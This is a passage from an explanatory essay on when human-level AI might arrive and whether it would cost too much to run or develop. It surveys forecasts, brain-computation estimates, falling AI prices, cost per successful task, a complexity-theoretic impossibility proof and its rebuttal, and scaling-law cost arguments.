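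The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson meant them as a starting point for others to revise after looking at what machines can do, and machines can do far more now than in 2021. The person in isolation wouldn't know about that progress, because each year they would hear only that there was still no AGI.

### Past predictions

Most forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have passed were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good expected that by 2000 there would be a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work. Chalmers lists some later forecasts. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that machines would begin improving themselves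 explosively by 2021. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil said in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030. Neither of these last two deadlines has passed.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to predictions that had already failed. If people always predict human-level AI in about twenty years, that figure probably reflects how people make predictions more than when the AI will arrive.

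Even a large collection of predicted dates for AGI is poor evidence on whether it will arrive, because somebody who thinks it never will has no date to contribute. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* describes an analysis with this problem. The analysis covers about 8,600 predictions made between 2009 and 2023, and the article reports its message as "when, not if".

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, blames over-promising for several "winters" in which AI research lost support. In Britain, for example, the government cut most of its funding for the field after a damning report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, a person who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Even many machine learning researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence",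 according to the society's report, AAAI (2025).

The AI winters are the best historical example of lost interest lowering the rate. They are also evidence that the rate is hard to reduce to zero, because researchers who stopped calling their work AI kept doing it, and today's language models grew out of that work.

The sceptics have a poor record as well. According to the AAAI report, only five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system with plain English, for instance by telling it to prefer whatever sounds most like Gandhi. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), forecasters gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's models solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026, about a year after the forecast. The forecasters had allowed for this,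 but they also gave a 40% chance that it would not happen by 2040.

In these examples, the optimists were mostly wrong about complete human-level machines, and the sceptics about particular abilities. Both mistakes are easy to make at once, because a machine can keep gaining surprising abilities while still lacking something that people need for ordinary work. Chalmers thought that many of the failed predictions had been reasonable at the time, so their failure should make us revise our beliefs, though he wasn't sure how. The failures seem to me a good reason to distrust exact dates, but a much weaker reason to think that human-level machines will never exist.

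### Current forecasts

In 2026, well-informed people have given dates for AGI that range from "already" to the middle of the century.

| Who, and when | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI, September 2026 | No fixed test | Already here, in his personal view |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, October 2026 | One system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
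| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | A system beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI, and *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) presents that definition alongside the company's statement that Astra probably marks the beginning of AGI. But when reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring success, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the report that Siegler quotes. He added that the term no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. If AGI is a spiritual concept, nobody can check a forecast that it will arrive.

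The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much more exact. The system must be commercially available. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, without exception. It can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The dates of 2050 and 2047 also apply only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance only in the late 2050s. They are also very unsure about the timing. If AGI does arrive this century, they give a 25% chance that it comes before about 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

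Strictly speaking, the panel was forecasting whether more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists. A member who expects AGI in 2035 might expect the others to argue about it until 2040. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a similar problem with another of the panel's questions. The institute had asked what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, but it reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and then corrected the wording.

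Other forecasters use easier milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Such an AI could arrive while machines are still bad at many other jobs. FutureSearch compares forecasts of when machines will be able to do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It notes that two well-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. A forecast that a few months of news can move in either direction is not a reliable guide to the exact year.

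Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first, and the 69-year gap cannot reflect a real difference in difficulty. Many of the researchers probably had no settled view and were swayed by the wording of the question.

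The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents to the AAAI's survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, about two thirds of them academics. The question included no date, so the result isn't a forecast about timing. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2030. The AAAI's researchers also criticised the systems of the time for struggling with long-term planning, being unable to learn continuously and lacking a human kind of memory for events. Astra's searchable notes partly address the last of these problems.

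Different definitions can explain only part of the gap of about twenty years between the forecasts of Hassabis and the institute's experts. His standard for mental ability is at least as high as theirs. He suggests testing whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 can work out general relativity, as Albert Einstein had by 1915. The experts' definition also requires the system to be for sale, cover every mainly non-physical occupation and stay within a cost limit. Those requirements might account for a few of the years, but most of the rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

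Hassabis may know things that the experts don't, since he can see models that his company hasn't released. He also runs a business that benefits if people believe AGI is near. Kanchwala reports that earlier in 2026 Hassabis was saying AGI was three to five years away, so he now expects it at an earlier date than he did then. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly said in January 2025 that he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, which means by January 2028.

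## Would a human-level machine cost too much to run?

Someone could accept any of these dates for AGI and still expect people to keep their jobs. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a machine can cost up to five times as much to run as the people it replaces, and few employers would pay that. Developers pay for training once, but employers would pay the higher running cost for as long as they used the machine. Until recently, no machine did enough useful work for researchers to learn much from its price, so they based their estimates on the human brain.

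### How much computing does a brain do?

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, assuming the right software already existed.

He gave most weight to a method that counts the signals passing between brain cells:

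1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections (synapses) between them.
2. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. A computer needs perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP to work out how one signal affects the neuron that receives it.

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range for the whole brain. He thought learning would probably fit within this range too, and that the brain's other chemical signals would add little because most are slower or rarer.

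The third step is the weak point of this method, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's biology matters. One very detailed model of a neuron would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a computer might not need to model each one.

Another method is to start with a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger, depending on whether we compare mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, which is all Moravec assumed it did. Neural networks that give a fuller prediction of the retina's signals use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which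 scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Estimates for the whole brain based on the retina therefore differ by a factor of up to 100 million.

Carlsmith tried the same approach with vision. A network that labels ten pictures a second, about as fast as people can, uses roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle guesses, which he called "very made-up", were that matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, and that the brain devotes 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity to this task. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

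Physics gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so an ideal computer with that much power could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The limit is only rough because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary arithmetic, but several of the experts were confident that the brain's real requirement is far lower.

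These methods disagree because they measure different things. Counting signals measures how active the brain is, and some of that activity may be unnecessary. Scaling up from a neural network measures how much computing present software uses, which may be more than the task needs, or too little because the network does only part of it. None of the methods gives the minimum computing needed. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to counting the bricks in the only bridge in town. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

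He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he saw a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

### From FLOP/s to dollars an hour

If a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs $3 an hour, Carlsmith's figures give the following prices for the computing in one hour of human-level thought.

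| FLOP/s | Place in Carlsmith's estimates | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of the main range | $0.03 |
| 10¹⁵ | Central figure | $3 |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of the main range | $300 |
| 10²¹ | Less than a 10% chance of needing more | $3 million |

At $3 the machine would cost less than almost any employee in a rich country, and at $300 it would cost more than most lawyers. Doubling the price of the chip would matter little compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

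The $3 is an assumption, but it seems reasonable given hardware prices. In 2020, according to Carlsmith, an Nvidia V100 chip cost about $10,000 and did up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten of them, doing up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s together, would have cost $100,000, or about $2.85 an hour over four years of continuous use. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by itself in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. AI chips now cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI. At $30,000, a chip would cost about 86 cents an hour over the same four years. Its owner must also pay for electricity, buildings and networking, and will want a profit.

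These are top speeds, and chips rarely reach them. Their arithmetic units sit idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or from other chips. If a chip ran at only 30% of its maximum, the $3 would become $10. Raw FLOP/s can therefore be a poor guide to how much work a chip will do. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that also covers memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the capacity available for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

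Memory could raise the price much more than waiting does. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses took up one byte, a brain would fill 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the synapses would take 1,250 of them, at $3,750 an hour. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whom Carlsmith cites, ran into this problem when he simulated a brain. He didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store its connections, so his program had to recompute them at every step.

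But those 1,250 chips could do far more computing than one brain needs. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they could in principle run 1,250 copies of the same mind at once, which brings the price back to $3 per copy. AI companies already spread their costs this way by serving many customers from one stored model. This works only if the copies share the same connections. If each copy learned its own job by changing its connections, as people do, it would need storage for its own changes. Learning on the job could therefore make a machine more expensive to run as well as harder to build.

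The brain's low power use, 20 watts, matters less to the cost of running a human-level machine than people often think. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used 10,000 times as much power would use $20 of electricity an hour. That is a lot of electricity, but an employer would compare its cost with a worker's wage, not with the cost of powering a brain.

### Ten conditions and a 0.4% chance

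*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known pessimistic calculation. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to be under $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

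| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Machines learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
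| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities will probably give a small number. Ten conditions at 90% each would give only 35%, and ten at 80% would give 11%. The multiplication is valid if all ten conditions are necessary and the probabilities are properly conditional, but it means no single condition explains the result. Even if running costs were certain to fall far enough, the product would be only 2.5%.

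The 16% for running costs depends heavily on their estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. At $3 an hour for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that much computing would cost $300,000 to $3 million an hour. They thought the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most 100-fold within 15 years. The machine would then have to run on about a thousandth of the computing they attribute to the brain. They thought this possible, since they gave only an 80% chance that an AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing and 10,000 times as much.

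We can check how much the brain estimate matters by changing only that. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, their assumptions do give about a 16% chance of getting below $25. Centring the curve on Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ instead raises that chance to almost 80%, and the total probability from 0.4% to about 2%.

Another reason to think 16% is too low is that it is supposed to be the chance of cheap running costs given that somebody has already invented the algorithms and a fast way of learning. Training a system involves running it a great many times. Developers could hardly have trained and tested a system that cost $1 million an hour to run, so a system they had managed to train would probably cost much less.

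Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AGI is possible, and they consider it much more likely after 2043. Their figure also covers robots, wars and chip factories, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that running costs will keep machines out of office work. Even by their numbers, high running costs look more like a reason for delay than a permanent barrier.

### What has happened to prices

Actual prices have been available since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given test score and found that it fell by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. The full report behind the article, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), used five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill.

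In their main example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, about 725 times less. That drop is unusually steep, since a price that fell 13-fold each year would be only about 47 times lower after 18 months.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye found that it fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen further than costs.

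*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall in price, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. It measured the price of completing a whole test instead of the price per token, which better reflects what a buyer pays because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. The rate also depends on the test. Earlier work that the paper cites found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

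In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a measure of each model's ability. The data covered the whole market for text and code, including models that were poor value. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given ability fell by about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 59%. The price of any particular model fell by only about 7% a year. Companies seldom cut a model's price much and instead release a better one at a similar price, so a customer who never switches models misses nearly all of the savings.

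| What the researchers compared | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% |
| Completing a test at a fixed level of performance (*The Price of Progress*) | 80% to 90% |
| List price per token at a fixed level of ability (Zhu) | About 40% |
| List price per token of the same model (Zhu) | About 7% |

Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task and could not establish one. However, the token counts for those tasks came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models that had offered the best value in Epoch AI's data, so the result doesn't contradict Roodman and Bye. But it means the evidence for steep price falls comes mainly from tests with definite answers, whereas employers mostly pay for work that has no definite answer.

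These prices give some reason to raise Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 16% estimate. They were pessimistic about hardware and very unsure about software, and much of the improvement since then has come from software. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell six times faster than the price of computing. But nobody has measured the price of matching everything a person can do, because no model has done it.

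### Why bills go up when prices go down

A company's AI bill is the price per token times the number of tokens per task times the number of tasks. If the price falls to a fifth, but each task uses ten times as many tokens and the company does twice as many tasks, a $1,000 bill becomes $4,000.

Both of the other numbers have been growing. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the number of tokens leading models use on each task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. Early models answered in a sentence or two. An agent may reason at length, write a program, read the error messages and try again, and it generates tokens at every step. Part of the increase in spending comes from people giving agents these longer jobs because agents can now do some of them.

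By April 2026, Nvidia had a team whose computing cost more than its staff. That comparison alone can't show whether AI is too expensive, because it leaves out how much work the computing did. Suppose ten people cost $2 million a year, use $3 million of computing and together do the work of forty. Each person's worth of work then costs $125,000, compared with $200,000 without the computing. If the same spending produced the work of only ten people, each person's worth would cost $500,000.

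### Are long tasks getting more expensive?

Ord makes a more serious argument about cost. In METR's tests, the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate has grown exponentially, but METR looks for the best a model can do without trying to limit spending. Ord says that if agents need ever more computing to finish longer tasks, they could become like Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

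To test this, he took a METR chart showing how the length of task each model could handle grew with spending. He divided the cost by the time a human would take to do the task, and compared the resulting hourly rate with $120 an hour for a software engineer.

Models were often very cheap at the task length that suited them best. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about 40 cents an hour at that length, though o3 cost $40 an hour. Models were much more expensive near the limit of their ability. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its limit of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as the engineer, and still failed half the time.

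Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He acknowledges that the chart covered few models and that he did not plot the costs against release dates. He also notes that METR had estimated the prices of the most expensive models from those of an older one, so the true figures may be several times lower. His hourly rates probably also overstate what typical tasks cost, because they are calculated from METR's limit on spending per task. A model might need a high limit to finish the hardest tasks but use only a small part of it on a typical one.

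Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities are often expensive at first, but argues that they don't stay expensive. Ord's comparison includes only models that were among the best available when they came out, so his figures don't show how the price of an ability changes afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about 3-fold in eight months, or about 5-fold a year.

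Developers make existing abilities cheaper by training small models to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and using better chips. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained by imitation seem more likely to fail on unfamiliar work, and that they do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may overstate the real one. It adds that a model may need to be above a certain size to be a good general agent.

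Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the most difficult tasks that machines can do may keep getting more expensive while each particular task gets cheaper. The prediction about human-level machines depends on how long it takes for a given task to become cheap enough. Suppose the first machine that can do everything a person can costs 100 times as much as the person. Its price would match the person's wage in less than two years if it fell 13-fold a year, in almost three years if it fell 5-fold a year, and in nine years if it fell by Zhu's 40% a year.

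All of these periods are short compared with the disagreement about when such a machine will exist. But they are right only if the price keeps falling at the same rate, and Roodman and Bye found that the fall slows. Suppose the price fell 10-fold in the first year, then about 3.2-fold, then 1.8-fold, with each year's factor the square root of the one before. As with Chalmers's shrinking improvements, the total would have a limit, here 100-fold. A machine that started at 1,000 times a person's wage would therefore never cost less than ten times that wage.

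The brain is the best reason to doubt that prices would stop falling at such a high level, because it shows that physics allows human-level intelligence to run on 20 watts. Engineers may never learn to build anything that efficient, but a machine wouldn't need to match the brain to be affordable. At $3 an hour for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, a machine that needed eight times as much computing power would still cost less than $25 an hour.

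### Paying for failures

An hourly price also leaves out the attempts that fail. A buyer who wants finished work has to pay for those too, and has to pay someone to find out which attempts they were. The figure that decides economic parity is therefore the cost per successful task, meaning all spending on attempts and on checking them, divided by the number of tasks done acceptably:

cost per successful task = (cost of a run + cost of checking it) / success rate.

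Suppose each run costs $20, a person charges $30 to check it, and 40% of runs succeed. A hundred runs then cost $5,000 and produce 40 acceptable results, or $125 each. If a person would charge $150 for the same work, the machine is slightly cheaper. The next table shows the same comparison at other success rates and with computing ten times cheaper.

| Success rate | Run costs $20 | Run costs $2 |
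|---|---|---|
| 20% | $250 | $160 |
| 33⅓% | $150 | $96 |
| 40% | $125 | $80 |
| 60% | $83 | $53 |
| 90% | $56 | $36 |

The machine breaks even with the person if it succeeds on one in three attempts. At Claude Fable 5's 15.8% success rate on freelance projects, the same costs would come to $316 per success. At 20%, checking alone would cost $150 per success, as much as the person, so the machine would only break even if computing were free. If the machine succeeded 40% of the time, raising that rate to 90% would save a buyer more than cutting the computing cost to a tenth.

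This is why a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of reaching a given test score doesn't mean a 13-fold fall in the price of work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article called the price of checked work "the price of trust" and predicted that it would fall much more slowly.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. That is reasonable if a model fails by bad luck, but often it fails because it lacks some ability the task requires. In the extreme case, the same 40% of tasks would succeed every time and retrying the rest would waste money. The best policy would then be to let the model try each task once and give the failures to a person. Each task would cost $50 for the attempt plus, 60% of the time, $150 for the person, an average of $140. The saving would shrink from $25 to $10.

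Mistakes that the checker misses add to the cost. If one accepted result in twenty contained a hidden error that cost $1,000 to fix, the average cost would rise by $50, making the machine in the first example more expensive than the person. People make hidden errors too, so a fair comparison would count only the machine's additional ones. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment in Epoch AI's trial contained a mistake that a hurried checker could have missed.

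Checking is cheapest when a program can do it. If automatic tests cut the $30 checking cost to almost nothing, the machine with a 40% success rate would cost about $50 per success instead of $125, even if the model didn't improve. So machines should become cheaper than people sooner for code and proofs than for reports, designs and other work that a person has to check.

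## Could a human-level machine cost too much to develop?

A human-level machine might be too expensive to develop even if it would be cheap to run. Developers pay for training before they know whether the result will be any good, and they also pay for failed runs and earlier, smaller experiments. If the total were more than any company or government would spend, human-level AI might never exist, even if it were possible in principle.

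### A proof that learning from data is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues go further. They claim to have proved that nobody can create human-like AI in a realistic amount of time by training it on data. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they agree that a suitable program exists, but they argue that it is too hard to find this way.

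They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dr. Ingenia can also draw on perfect examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would. For a new situation s, the program must satisfy

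Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, so |Bₛ| / |B| is the success rate of a program that picks at random. The situation's description is n bits long. The margin ε(n) can be tiny and shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If a quarter of all behaviours were suitable, a program that chose a suitable one 26% of the time could be good enough. Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program with a probability that is not negligible.

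The proof shows that a fast way to do this would also solve a problem that has no fast solution:

1. In the other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1. They promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The task is to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
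3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
4. We could then test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat the whole process several times. If any program did clearly better than a coin, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, it almost certainly would not.
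5. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. Under the standard assumption about such problems, their worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed power of n. If, for example, the number of steps doubled with each extra bit, a chip that did 10¹⁵ steps a second would take about one second for a 50-bit situation and 40 million years for a 100-bit one. A hundred bits is only about a dozen letters of text.

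Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human until somebody tests it rigorously. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could make and join the pieces quickly, they would have a fast method for the whole.

### What the proof assumes about people

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap in the third step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can sample quickly. If a method learned human behaviour but failed on these more général examples, we could conclude nothing from it about Perfect-vs-Chance.

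Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work if we replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012, or even to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey. The theorem establishes that for every fast learning method there is some set of data on which it fails. To reach van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion, we would also need to know that every such method fails on human behaviour.

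Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and writers mostly follow grammar. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to try some kinds of pattern before others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small-shape detectors to every part of a picture.

Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can scramble a message with a secret key, and no program could predict the result from examples without the key. But other people couldn't predict it either, so a machine wouldn't need to predict it to match them. Guerzhoy thinks a successful repair would require a precise definition of "human-like", and then a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn and that matters. He does not claim to have proved that human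 behaviour is feasible to learn.

His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. There is also evidence that ordinary conversation is not among the hard cases. A random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, but a language model's reply usually is, so the model does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that success at one level of complexity can't refute their theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations become more complex. That is true, but for the same reason the theorem doesn't show that the situations people deal with are complex enough to be out of reach.

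Children also learn human behaviour from data, in under twenty years. They can do this because evolution gave them a very good inductive bias. The theorem doesn't address how much it would cost engineers to find one as good.

### Pricing a scaled-up text predictor

Other pessimistic arguments start from what training has cost so far. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as training computing grows. For text it usually looks like this:

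error = E + A / C^α,

where C is the training computing, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Only the second term, the reducible error, gets smaller.

A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, uses such a law to estimate the cost of a machine whose writing nobody could tell from a person's over the length of a research paper. For an ideal judge, who knows how likely the person and the machine each are to write each token, the reducible error equals the average evidence per token of human text that a person wrote it. If the error is 0.1 bits per token, 100 tokens give the judge an average of 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. If it fell to 0.01 bits, the judge would need 1,000 tokens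 to be equally sure. Real judges miss much of this evidence, but if they miss the same share at every length, they would also need ten times as much text when the error falls tenfold.

On the post's figures, matching a person over a whole paper meant cutting GPT-4's reducible error 27-fold. With α at 0.153, that would take

27^(1/0.153) ≈ 2 billion

times as much computing as GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the bill would be $20 quadrillion, about 200 years of world output. Even if the world spent half its income on the project, and that income grew by 2% a year, the post puts completion in 2133.

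The post concludes that the first AGI will not be a scaled-up GPT trained only to predict lightly filtered text, and will need something else, such as better data or a better design. It does not conclude that AGI is impossible. Whole brain emulation would probably arrive sooner than the scaled-up GPT.

The estimate depends enormously on α, as the table shows.

| α | Extra computing to halve the reducible error | Extra computing to cut it 27-fold |
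|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 million times | 4 × 10²⁸ times |
| 0.10 | 1,000 times | 2 × 10¹⁴ times |
| 0.153 | 93 times | 2 billion times |
| 0.20 | 32 times | 14 million times |
| 0.30 | 10 times | 59,000 times |

Researchers estimate α from training runs that cover only part of this range, and nobody knows whether it would stay the same over another factor of two billion. Raising it from 0.14 to 0.17, a difference hardly visible on a graph, would cut the cost by a factor of about 60.

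Some of the post's other assumptions understate the machine's cost. The forum post *When will we spend enough to train transformative AI* puts the cost of training the largest models of 2023 at $100 million or more, not $10 million. Developers also commonly increase model size and the amount of training text together, so the computing required grows with the square of either. Two billion times the computing would therefore require about 45,000 times as much text, and the supply would run out.

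However, the calculation holds the price of computing fixed for more than a century. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, it would buy two billion times as much after about 64 years. A more basic problem is that the post treats resemblance to humans as the measure of intelligence. A model can write a correct proof in a style no mathematician would use, and an ideal judge would immediately recognize that a machine wrote it.

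### Rewarding right answers

OpenAI tried building a much larger text predictor. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes how Microsoft built an enormous computer to train the successor to GPT-4. Lockwood helped support such a training run as a Microsoft engineer. OpenAI released the resulting model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025 and had withdrawn it from the public by July.

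GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's main model of the time. Lockwood infers from the price that it needed about 120 chips to answer a single request, compared with eight for the smaller model. It was also difficult to train because the chips were among the first off the production line, and engineers had to deal around the clock with faults nobody had seen before. Lockwood thinks the improvement was too small to justify the expense and effort. Although GPT-4.5, the largest text predictor, disappointed people who wanted it to do more, it was very good at seeming human, and judges took it for the human in 73% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

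Meanwhile, OpenAI had trained its first reasoning model, probably on a smaller and older computer, though Lockwood is guessing this from release dates and what the companies did not announce. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. A model trained this way is no longer limited to imitating its examples, and its error at predicting text is a much weaker guide to what it can do.

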